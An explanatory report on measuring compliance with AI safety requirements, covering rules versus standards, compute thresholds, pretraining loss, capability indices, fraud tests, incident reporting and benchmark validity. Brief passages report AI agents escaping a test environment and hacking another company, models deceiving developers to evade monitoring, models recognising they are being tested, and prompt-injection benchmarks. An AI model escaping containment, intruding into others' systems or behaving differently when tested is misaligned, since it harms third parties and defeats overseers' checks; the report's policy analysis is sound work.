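# Measuring compliance with AI safety requirements: numerical metrics and qualitative guidelines

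## What a compliance metric is and how it differs from a guideline

A compliance metric is a quantity, with a stated way of measuring it, that a company, auditor or regulator uses to decide whether an AI developer or system has met a requirement. A requirement is anything the developer or system must do or avoid under a law, a technical standard, a code or a company's own policy. Many AI requirements have no metric. For example, the European Union's AI Act requires "appropriate levels" of robustness in high-risk systems but, as *Governance-as-Code* (2026) points out, gives no number. A guideline like this gives developers a goal, but someone still has to decide how much is enough.

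One safety requirement might be that a chatbot must not help users commit fraud. A possible metric is the share of test requests about fraud, such as requests for a fake supplier invoice or a script for a fake call from a bank, on which the chatbot gives usable help. The pass mark is the value the metric must reach for the requirement to count as met, say 2% or less. This figure and the others used for the fraud example below are illustrative.

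A trigger threshold is also a number in a legal text, but it determines whether the obligation applies. A law could limit the fraud requirement to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) includes a case study of US chemical safety rules that apply only to firms using more than a specified amount of certain chemicals. A firm that exceeds that amount becomes subject to the rules but has not violated them by doing so.

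*Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (2026) describes software that stores the parts of a metric separately. One record names what to measure and the acceptance threshold, a function computes the value, and an engine compares the value with the threshold and reports whether the requirement is satisfied. Without a threshold, the engine can't make that comparison. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), which sorts the ways developers fall short of the AI Act into types, lists a missing threshold as its own type and does not accept "better than baseline" as a substitute. By that standard, the chatbot in the fraud example would pass while still helping on 30% of requests, if its predecessor had helped on 40%.

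A yes-or-no answer may be too crude. Marino and Lane (2026) argue in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* that AI systems now change too fast for human assessors, so algorithms will have to check compliance. They acknowledge the view that compliance is "not binary" and grant that real grey areas would put their whole plan in doubt. They also find a single overall score insufficient, because whoever repairs the system needs to know which provision it breaches and where.

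### One requirement in three forms

A lawmaker can write the fraud requirement in at least three ways.

| Form | Wording | Who gives it content, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | Take appropriate measures to stop the chatbot from helping users commit fraud. | Each developer guesses before release; a regulator or court decides afterwards. |
| Process duty | Test the chatbot for help with fraud before release, and keep records. | The regulator names the steps in advance; the developer then designs the tests at its own expense. |
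| Performance rule | Give usable help on no more than 2% of the requests in a defined fraud test. | The regulator or a standards body, before anyone acts. |

Under the principle, an inspector compares what the developer did with a judgment of what would have been appropriate. Much of the Hiroshima Code of Conduct, the voluntary G7 code of 2023 for developers of advanced AI, consists of principles of this kind. Under the process duty, the inspector looks for test records. A developer that ran the tests, found that its chatbot helped on 40% of requests and recorded the result has complied with the wording in the table. Under the performance rule, the inspector needs only the test result, so a developer that never considered fraud but happened to build a cautious chatbot passes. China's standard for generative AI services contains numerical rules of this type.

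Requirements for AI differ in how much the text settles in advance and in whether they target the developer's procedures or the system's behaviour. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) places requirements for advanced AI on a spectrum of specificity. At one end is the principle that such systems "should be safe and secure", and at the other is a rule that developers must evaluate them for dangerous capabilities by following a set protocol. That rule is precise, but it targets procedures. As worded, a developer complies by running the evaluation, whatever it finds. Legal scholars have studied both distinctions, mostly before anyone was regulating chatbots.

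### Settling the content before or after the conduct

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, deals with the first matter, and separates the two by timing. A rule has its content before people act. A standard gets its content afterwards, when a court or agency applies it to what they did. (The vocabulary is a trap here. A technical standard for AI that specifies tests and pass marks consists of rules in Kaplow's sense, while "take appropriate measures" is a standard.)

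The timing moves the costs around. Rules typically cost more to create, because somebody has to work out the right answer in advance. Standards tend to cost more to use: each person subject to one has to estimate what it will turn out to mean, and an adjudicator has to work that out again for past conduct. Suppose a regulator would spend €2 million on building and checking a fraud test, while interpreting "appropriate measures" costs each developer €100,000 in lawyers' and engineers' time. With five developers the principle is cheaper, at €500,000. With 200 developers it costs €20 million, ten times the price of the test, and that is before any court has heard a case. (The sum leaves out what developers would pay to run the test, and it assumes that one test suits them all, which is a large assumption.)

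Kaplow also argues that when people can easily find out how a rule applies to what they are planning, they are more likely to follow it than a standard whose content is decided only later. This delay matters for fraud because the victims have already lost their money by the time a court explains what "appropriate" meant.

Kaplow also distinguishes when a rule's content is set from how detailed the rule is. A fraud test forbids too much if it lowers a chatbot's score for explaining invoice scams to a company's accounts staff. It forbids too little if it has no questions about cloned voices. Both faults arise because the test is crude. A more detailed test, still fixed in advance, would have fewer of these faults but cost more to write.

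There is a halfway arrangement, in which the developer fixes the number but has to do so beforehand and in the open. *Governance-as-Code* proposes this for the AI Act's "appropriate levels" of robustness. The developer's pass mark is

$$\tau_{\text{deploy}} = \max(\tau_{\text{floor}},\ \tau_{\text{baseline}} - \delta)$$

where τ_baseline is the pass rate the developer claimed in its technical documentation, δ is the largest drop it declares tolerable, and τ_floor is a minimum for the field, which a published benchmark or an official standard supplies. A checker then confirms that the measured pass rate reaches the declared mark and that the declared mark is no lower than the floor. If a developer claims that its chatbot refuses 98% of fraud requests and tolerates a drop of 3 points, its pass mark is 95%. If it claims only 91%, the subtraction gives 88%, and a floor of 90% takes over. A developer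 therefore gains by claiming little, and the protection comes mostly from the floor, which somebody else still has to set.

### Regulating plans, actions or results

Coglianese and Lazer address the second matter, what a requirement aims at. They divide a firm's activity into planning, acting and output, and classify regulation by the stage it targets. Technology-based regulation prescribes actions or equipment, such as a particular fraud filter that every chatbot must run. Performance-based regulation prescribes a result and lets the firm choose how to achieve it. Management-based regulation, their main interest, requires the firm to plan. The firm must identify hazards, write procedures to control them, monitor whether the procedures work and correct them when they do not. The process duty in the fraud example is a small piece of management-based regulation.

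In their analysis, which type of rule a regulator can use depends on how much it costs to measure the result and on how similar the regulated firms are, to each other and over time. Performance rules are workable when measurement is cheap, and technology rules when firms are similar and their technology is stable. If neither condition holds, the regulator can still require firms to plan.

US meat inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which does not reveal bacteria. Laboratory tests do, but meat sometimes has to ship before the results come back, and plants differ too much for regulators to prescribe one technique for all of them. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture therefore issued rules based on Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP). Each plant had to find the points in its own process where it could control contamination, set a limit for each point, monitor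 whether it met those limits, and keep records.

Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, think AI belongs in the same category. They call uniform performance tests for AI as a whole unrealistic because AI tools vary so much in design and use, and change so quickly. They see the AI Act's demand for a "continuous iterative process" of risk management as a sign that lawmakers have come to a similar view. They allow for exceptions. An AI-assisted car brake can take the same test as any other brake, and a rule might require a chatbot to answer a request for self-harm instructions with details of a crisis line. Fraud is a harder case than either, because the same fake invoice can be used to steal money or to teach a training course, but it is still narrow enough for somebody to write a test.

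But such a test does not quite measure the harm that matters, which is money lost, and losses are hard to trace back to a chatbot. Coglianese and Lazer accept proxies for a result as long as they correlate well with it, so a performance rule for fraud depends entirely on whether test results correlate well with money lost.

Management-based regulation requires the firm to work out the content of the rules before it acts, on the theory that the firm knows its own process best. The regulator still has to judge whether the firm's plan is good, which meat inspectors mostly could not do. They could check only whether a plant followed its plan. Officials in the two largest inspection offices estimated in 2002 that reviewing all the plans in their areas would take up to five more years.

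Firms also need a reason to plan honestly. In Coglianese and Lazer's model, a firm under no legal pressure plans when the payoff it expects from acting on the plan, E(M), exceeds the cost of planning, C_p. It then carries out the plan if the actual payoff, M, is positive. A 10% chance of finding a $1 million saving makes E(M) $100,000, so the firm plans if planning costs less than that. If there is also a 10% chance that planning uncovers a problem the regulator will force the firm to fix for $2 million, E(M) falls to minus $100,000 and the firm would prefer not to plan.

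Testing a chatbot for fraud is planning in this sense. A law that required developers to fix every weakness they found, but not to look for any, would favour developers that never tested. A voluntary code can work without enforcement only where testing and repair pay for themselves.

### Counting procedures and measuring safety

A regulator could report that 95% of developers tested their chatbots for fraud before release. Even if accurate, that figure measures what organisations did, while the share of fraud requests on which a chatbot helps measures how the system behaves. The two figures can diverge, and the meat programme gives an idea of how far.

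In 2000–01 the Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 plants in depth, less than 1% of the total, and found significant violations of the HACCP requirements in 44 of them, nearly always because the hazard analysis was incomplete. The programme was failing by this procedural measure, but the department's meat samples from before and after it began showed that *Salmonella* had become less common by about 10 to 60%, depending on the product. Coglianese and Lazer warn that this comparison does not control for other causes. One possible cause is the limits on *Salmonella* itself that the department had set alongside the planning requirements. The figures therefore do not establish that planning made meat safer, but they do show that someone who had only the count of violations would not have known that contamination was falling.

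The error can also run the other way. US inspectors visited fish processors once a year, and in about half the visits the production line they had picked was not running, so they read the paperwork instead. Tidy records may describe a safe plant, or they may come from a firm that left out the hazards an inspector was unlikely to notice.

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) calls risk-based AI regulation "incomplete" without a measurable definition of risk, and notes that providers largely certify their own compliance under the AI Act. If the test is defined, an outsider who doubts the certificate can at least repeat the test.

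### Benchmarks, red teaming and audits

Most evidence about AI compliance comes from three kinds of exercise. One is the benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models on equal terms. Benchmarks do not cover everything the law does. COMPL-AI, a project that *VERA* (2026) describes, translates the AI Act's principles into 18 technical requirements but connects only 12 of them to public benchmarks. Its creators say it is not official auditing software.

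*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) noted the lack of compliance benchmarks for unlawful requests and outlined one. It would measure how well a system refuses these requests, including under adversarial pressure and over several turns of conversation. It would also measure how often the system refuses lawful requests, so that a chatbot could not get a perfect score by refusing everything.

In red teaming, people or programs attack a system to find out how it fails. This mainly produces a list of weaknesses. Because the attackers look where they expect trouble, their success rate is not an estimate of how often the system would help ordinary users with fraud.

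An audit is a check against stated criteria by someone other than the people who did the work, and it may cover the records, the system or both. Coglianese and Lazer expect auditors whom the firm chooses and pays to be at least slightly more lenient than government inspectors. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) argues that an audit verdict is static while the system stays in use. It proposes that a panel of language models continuously score the system's live outputs, with a minimum threshold for each legal criterion, so that a pass mark applies to the chatbot people are using as well as to the version that was tested.

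## Choosing what to measure and turning a written requirement into a test

A regulator that wants chatbots to cause less fraud can measure four things, all of which existing rules use: the computation used to train a model, what the trained model is able to do, what it does when tested, and the damage once people are using it. The earlier measures are easier to obtain and are available in time to prevent harm, but the later ones are closer to what the regulator cares about.

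### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs). For the main training run of a standard language model, a common estimate is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text comes to about 9 × 10²⁴ operations.

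That is just under the threshold in the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer then has two weeks to notify the European Commission and takes on extra duties, such as evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents. The developer can argue that a model above the threshold does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it as posing such risk. The legal criterion is whether the model has "high-impact capabilities", and the Act uses compute as a proxy for them.

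California's frontier AI law of 2025, known as SB 53, uses two trigger thresholds. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run. Its heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

Training compute is a useful metric because developers can estimate it before training starts, whereas tests of a finished model have to wait, and because it involves no test questions that could leak. But compute measures an input to training, and the amount needed for a given result keeps falling. If training methods became three times as efficient each year (an illustrative rate), a capability that took 10²⁶ operations would take about 10²⁵ two years later, and a threshold fixed at 10²⁶ would miss it.

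Something like this has already happened. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, he attributes this to rapid algorithmic progress, which has made compute a poor indicator of what a model can do. He also thinks a developer could stay at the frontier in future without any single training run exceeding 10²⁶ operations.

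In *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) notes that the disclosed figure includes reinforcement learning, so Anthropic is counting compute much as SB 53 does. Another commenter points out that the word "most" in the disclosure leaves room for the largest models to have used more, so Anthropic may still be a frontier developer under the law. But SB 53 requires transparency reports and incident reports only for individual frontier models, so a Claude model below 10²⁶ operations would be exempt from both, however capable it was.

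The obvious fix is to lower the threshold. Anthropic has called since June 2026 for a threshold of 10²⁵ operations for large developers, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that this would impose costs on smaller developers and favour rich laboratories. He said the proposed threshold was about 100 times lower than the roughly 10²⁷ operations associated with leading models. According to Kaplan's disclosure four days later, that comparison is off by a factor of more than ten for most Claude models. The concern about small firms is easier to address, since a law can add a revenue condition, as California's does. A lower threshold would still go out of date, though later than the current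 one.

### Measured capability

The alternative is to measure what the model can do, and here the two leading American laboratories disagree about method. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues for a quantity that developers already track during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. The quantity is the model's average surprise at each next token in a text it has not seen:

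$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Here N is the number of tokens in the test text, p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and L is the pretraining loss. Perplexity is e raised to the power L. A loss of 0.7 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the right tokens is about 50%.

Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when the loss on OpenAI's test text reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.7. He proposes common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would commit not to cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour better. Loss is appealing because it is a single number, available before the later stages of training, that may help developers anticipate abilities nobody has thought to test.

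It would also have to be agreed quickly. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a trend to OpenAI's published figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. OpenAI's unreleased November model has a loss of 0.732. At the recent rate, a further fall of 0.032, to 0.700, would take about two and a half months.

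Loss per token is not comparable between models that split text into tokens differently, so it cannot serve as the unit for a shared limit. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, observes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total surprise of 1,000 units. If one splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,600, their losses per token are 0.77 and 0.63, and only the second has crossed a limit of 0.7. Dividing by the number of characters would remove this difference, but the companies would also have to use the same passage. At present, OpenAI measures loss on its own code and Anthropic on different data.

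Kaplan's main objection goes deeper. Pretraining loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. His comparison of older OpenAI models sets their pretraining loss beside Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which a higher score means a more capable model:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
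|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, the more capable model. Three Claude Sonnet models from 2024 and 2025 show the same pattern, with losses all close to 0.279 but index scores of 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

Kaplan also fears the effect of the limit on developers. A cap on pretraining alone would push them to put smaller models through heavier reinforcement learning, in which one badly designed reward can teach bad conduct. In an automated audit of four recent Claude models, the score for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest, with lower being better. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary, and the largest model was also the one that most often seemed to recognise the test. (He adds that developers could make their loss look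 worse at almost no cost, a matter of gaming.)

The index he prefers combines many benchmarks. The research organisation Epoch AI, which devised the original, models the score of model m on benchmark b as

$$s_{m,b} = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1, C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The fit finds the values of C, D and α that best match all the known scores at once, so models can share a scale even if they took different tests, as long as the tests overlap enough. When every model scores near 100% on an old benchmark, harder ones take over the work of telling them apart.

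Kaplan would keep pretraining loss as an early warning. He would add a capability index for the fully trained model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research and how far humans remain involved. He would also have independent evaluators, working inside the laboratories with employee-like access, test models before release. He supports a pause of some days between finishing a powerful internal model and using it for AI research, to allow time for evaluation. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports broader measures of this kind for one company: the share of AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and where its compute goes.

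These measure capability better than a count of operations does, though the results depend on how much effort the tester makes. The index scores for Claude models come from Anthropic's best internal set-up and those for OpenAI's models from the public one, so a small gap between the two companies' scores means little. A capability score also can't show whether a chatbot helps with fraud. A model that can write a convincing fake letter from a bank can also write a real one for the bank, and a limit on that skill would forbid both. Capability scores are more useful for deciding which models need closer examination.

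### Behaviour under test

The 2% fraud rule measures conduct. A tester sends the chatbot requests and records its replies. China's standard for generative AI services works the same way, setting a minimum refusal rate for questions that a service should refuse and a maximum for questions that it should answer. Such a test measures the required behavior itself, and its result is available before any customer has lost money and can be traced to one identifiable system. If the system fails, the developer also has the offending replies to work from.

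A test covers only the conditions its designers thought to create. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* (Tiedrich, 2026), citing the 2026 International AI Safety Report, notes that evaluations often fail to predict real-world performance, either because the results are inflated or because the test environment differs too much from the real world. A fraud test made of single typed questions would miss a user who spends an hour building up a false story, or one who asks for harmless-looking pieces and assembles them elsewhere. Some models can also detect that they are being tested.

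### Harm in use

Counting actual harm avoids that problem, because the conditions are real by definition. SB 53 does this through its duty to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law lists four kinds of incident:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (its trained parameters), or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
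- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model's use of deception against its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain conduct, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, or a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

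In 2026 OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that state officials said the breach did not meet the reporting threshold. The law's wording makes that conclusion easy to understand. Two of the four categories require death or bodily injury, and a break-in at a software company need not hurt anyone. Another requires harm on the scale of a catastrophe. The deception category comes closest, since the agents had escaped OpenAI's test environment. But an agent can escape without deceiving its developer, and the deception must also demonstrate a materially higher risk of the 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

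So a model can break into another company's systems without its developer having to report it in California. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked the state to strengthen it after the hack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company did notify EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. The brief adds that EU rules do not require an independent investigation or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers.

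The high threshold fits awkwardly with the purpose of SB 53, which *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) describes as generating evidence about AI risks to inform later policy. Catastrophes are hopefully rare, so a register limited almost entirely to them will stay nearly empty whether developers are careful or just lucky. GovAI recommends that governments also require reports of near misses and of incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. That would yield more data, but someone would have to define a near miss, and developers that look harder for them would report more.

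A threshold of this type is even worse at catching fraud. Suppose a chatbot helps 10,000 people steal $5,000 each. The total loss is $50 million, but no single case would be reportable, because each is a separate crime by a human and falls far below $1 billion. A law could count total losses instead, but those losses would be difficult to trace back to a chatbot. For this requirement, behaviour under test is the most usable of the four quantities, and the remaining work is to build the test.

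### From the requirement to the number

A tester cannot directly run a requirement such as "The chatbot must not help users commit fraud" as a test. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-level method for getting from such a phrase to a number, adapted from political science, where researchers have long had to measure concepts like democracy. The background concept is the loose collection of meanings that people attach to a term. The systematised concept is one explicit definition chosen from those meanings. The instrument is the tool that produces the data, such as a set of prompts with a grading guide. The measurements are the results a tester gets by applying the instrument.

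| Level | Fraud example | What someone must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Helping users commit fraud, in all the senses that prosecutors, banks and victims give it | Whose understanding to consult |
| Systematised concept | Giving a user with no special skills material that he or she could use, with little further work, to get money from a person or business by deception | Which frauds, which users, what counts as help |
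| Instrument | 200 written requests, 40 for each of five frauds, with a grading guide and a grader | Wording, number of attempts, who or what grades |
| Measurements | 200 labels, one for each reply, and the share labelled "help" | How to weight and combine the labels |

Wallach and colleagues complain that AI evaluators often jump straight from the background concept to the instrument. Whoever writes the grading guide then has to define the concept, and in effect completes the requirement. Each decision in the right-hand column can change the verdict, though it may look like a technical detail.

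The law is a starting point for deciding which frauds to test. England's Fraud Act 2006, for example, covers dishonestly making a false representation with the intention of gaining something or causing a loss. This includes fake invoices, calls from someone pretending to be a bank, and a seller's lies about a used car. The test covers only five frauds, and somebody has to justify that selection, for instance by the number of victims or the money lost.

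The selection then needs weights. Suppose the chatbot gives usable help on 6 of the 200 requests, or 3%, which fails a 2% pass mark. Five of the six came from the 40 requests for a bank-call script, a rate of 12.5%, and one from the other 160 requests, a rate of 0.6%. Equal numbers of requests for each fraud treat the five as equally important. If bank calls make up only 5% of the fraud requests that real users send, the weighted rate is

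$$0.05 \times 12.5\% + 0.95 \times 0.625\% \approx 1.2\%$$

and the chatbot passes. If they account for half of the money that victims lose, and the regulator weights by losses, the rate is about 6.6%. The replies are the same in every case.

The test has to define which users the requirement covers. A chatbot cannot tell whether a request for a fake invoice comes from a thief or a trainer, and either may state an innocent purpose. One definition counts only requests in which the user makes a criminal purpose clear. It is easy to grade but will miss any fraudster who does not reveal that purpose. Another counts any reply that a fraudster could use, whatever the stated reason, and will penalise the chatbot for helping the trainer. A compromise is to define the user by what the chatbot could reasonably infer from the conversation, which is closer to how people judge one another but harder to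 write into a grading guide.

Persistence belongs here too. If each attempt has an independent 3% chance of success, a user who tries ten times has a chance of

$$1 - 0.97^{10} \approx 26\%$$

of getting help at least once. Real attempts are not independent (a user learns from refusals, and some requests never work), so this is only a rough indication. But "helps on 3% of requests" and "helps a quarter of determined users" may describe the same chatbot, and the regulator has to choose which it wants to limit.

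**What counts as help.** Suppose that besides the 6 replies a fraudster could use unchanged, another 14 contain a partial draft or useful hints. If hints count, the rate rises from 3% to 10%. If help means something the user could not have found with a web search, perhaps only 3 of the 6 qualify, and the rate falls to 1.5%, which passes. Each definition is defensible, but counting hints counts against a chatbot that explains how scams work, which potential victims also need to know. The web-search definition better measures the harm the chatbot adds, but it requires the grader to know what a search would have found, and it ignores the time that a finished script saves.

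For longer conversations, testers often have a second language model play the user. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an experiment on simulated shop customers in which the tested system's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Variation that large could determine whether a system meets a 2% pass mark, so a rule on fraud would need to specify the simulated user as carefully as the requests.

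Keeping the levels apart lets different people dispute different parts. A bank's fraud team or a victims' charity can dispute the definition of help without reading any code. The tester can also update the instrument without changing the definition. When fraudsters start using cloned voices, the tester adds new requests and keeps the same systematised concept, provided that it refers to obtaining money by deception and not to emails. If the results look wrong, the tester goes back up the levels, using validity checks to find out whether the fault lies in the grading, the requests or the definition.

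### Two attempts to connect the AI Act to tests

Turning one sentence about fraud into a test takes a few weeks of work. The AI Act has 113 articles, so some people have tried to save labour by using existing benchmarks.

COMPL-AI, which Guldimann and colleagues at ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI published in 2024, starts from the law. They derived the 18 technical requirements from six principles behind the Act, such as transparency and technical robustness, then assembled a suite of 27 benchmarks that fitted the requirements. For example, they turned the Act's demand for cybersecurity into a requirement of resilience to cyberattack, which the suite tests partly with prompts designed to make a model abandon its instructions. Each benchmark gives a score between 0 and 1.

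The team ran the suite on 12 language models and found shortcomings, particularly in robustness, safety, diversity and fairness. Reuters reported at the time that Claude 3 Opus had the highest average, 0.89, while Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat scored 0.42 on resisting hijacked instructions. These models are long out of date, but the scores are still hard to interpret because the Act contains no figure to compare them with. Nobody can tell from the law whether 0.89 is enough, or whether a strong result on privacy may make up for a weak one on hijacking, as it does in an average. Marino and Lane use COMPL-AI as their example of an aggregate score that doesn't show a developer what to fix.

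A team that reuses an existing benchmark also adopts its definition of what is being measured. One of COMPL-AI's tests for bias is BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes written for American English. BBQ is a respectable measure of the systematised concept its creators had in mind, but that concept may not match discrimination as European law understands it. A team that begins by searching for available benchmarks can easily forget to check whether it does.

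Bench-2-CoP, by Prandi and colleagues (2025), works in the opposite direction, starting with 194,955 questions from widely used benchmarks. A language model, whose judgments the researchers validated, classified each question by the capability or tendency it tests, using the taxonomy that accompanies the AI Act's code of practice for general-purpose models. On average, 61.6% of the questions relevant to the regulation concerned the tendency to hallucinate, meaning to state falsehoods with confidence, and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance, leaving about 7% for everything else in the taxonomy. The researchers found no questions on evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development, three capabilities central to scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system.

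This result applies only to the benchmarks in the study, which consist of questions, so Caban overstates it by describing it as zero coverage in the entire public benchmark corpus. Testing whether a model can copy itself to another computer requires a task in which the model can use a computer, since asking it a question would reveal little. The UK AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of such tasks on self-replication, in April 2025, some months before Bench-2-CoP appeared. The number of questions also doesn't measure their quality, and ten good tasks on evading oversight might be more useful than 10,000 trivia questions.

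The finding still counts against the common practice of running popular benchmarks and filing the scores as evidence of compliance. A developer that does this will have many results on hallucination and none on whether its model can evade human oversight. Averaging the scores would hide the gap, because a capability that no question tests cannot lower the average. A list of the law's requirements, with the tests for each written beside it, would at least show which requirements have no test.

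## Checking whether the metric is valid

A test paired with a requirement may still measure the wrong thing. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports the conclusion someone draws from a measurement. For example, if a chatbot gives usable help on 1% of the fraud requests, that may be good evidence that it refuses typed requests for those five frauds, but it is much weaker evidence that criminals get little use out of the chatbot.

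Many benchmark designers offer no evidence of validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced a language-model benchmark, selected from 46,114 papers at six leading conferences. A team of 29 experts coded each paper's definitions, tasks, scoring and claims. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark measured the intended property, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. These percentages are approximate because the coding required judgment. When reviewers coded 46 of the papers twice, their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The review excludes tests that companies publish without peer review.

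An assessor can put the fraud test through six checks.

| Check | What the assessor asks | Evidence that would fail the fraud test |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage (content validity) | Do the requests span the whole requirement? | Victims lose large sums to a kind of fraud that the test omits. |
| Agreement (convergent validity) | Do other measures of the same property give similar results? | A bank's own fraud test puts the same chatbots in a different order. |
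| Separation (discriminant validity) | Does the score differ from measures of other properties? | The score mostly follows general ability. |
| Prediction (predictive validity) | Do better scores go with less harm later? | Chatbots that pass turn up in as many fraud cases per user as chatbots that fail. |
| Transfer (external validity) | Does the result hold for real users and conditions? | The same chatbot helps far more often in long conversations. |
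| Reliability | Does repeating the measurement give the same result? | Two graders pick out different replies as help. |

Reliability is the last check here, but low reliability undermines the others, because a score that is mostly noise will not correlate well with any other measure.

### Coverage of the requirement

Assessing coverage depends more on judgment than on statistics. The assessor compares the test's requests with a list of frauds from another source, such as banks' records of losses, to find any that the test misses.

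Gaps tend to arise when designers use whatever material is at hand. In 12.3% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, every test item came from a readily available data set. They give the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score on that exam does not predict how well it handles harder ones. Similarly, 200 requests modelled on a public archive of scam emails could cover email fraud thoroughly but barely cover phone fraud.

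The definition of the property may also be at fault. Of the papers, 78.2% defined the property they were testing, but nearly half of those definitions concerned contested ideas such as "harmlessness". Where a property has several parts, Bean and colleagues recommend measuring each one separately. For the fraud test, this means publishing a rate for each of the five frauds as well as the average.

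### Agreement with other measures

To check whether two tests of the same property agree, the assessor runs the same chatbots through both and compares the rankings. The usual statistic is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compares how 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety, rank 53 models. It groups the benchmarks by what their creators said they measured, and excludes eight whose rankings were uninformative or unstable. Capability benchmarks in the same group ranked the models similarly. Within the groups for refusal, detecting unsafe content and bias, many correlations between benchmarks were near zero or negative, so a model that does well on one refusal benchmark may do badly on another.

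"Refusal" may name several properties that vary independently, so Desai and colleagues do not conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly made. Even if the benchmarks are well made, a law that required a good score on "a recognised refusal benchmark" would let each developer choose the one on which its model scored best.

The same problem appears in tests of agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as email. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that three agent-safety benchmarks ranked the same 18 models differently. Llama 3.1 8B ranked safest on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. It ranked second to last on InjecAgent, which tests whether an agent obeys instructions that an attacker has hidden in its data. The two benchmarks measure different behaviours, so neither result is wrong, but a buyer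 who saw only one score would be misled about the model's safety.

Wang and colleagues also show that correlations between benchmarks are unreliable when few models are tested. With seven models, AgentHarm appeared to conflict with a third benchmark (a correlation of −0.64), but with 18 models the correlation was +0.02. When they drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. A regulator that oversees only a few chatbots therefore can't learn much from comparing how two tests rank them, and would do better to compare the tests' verdicts on each request.

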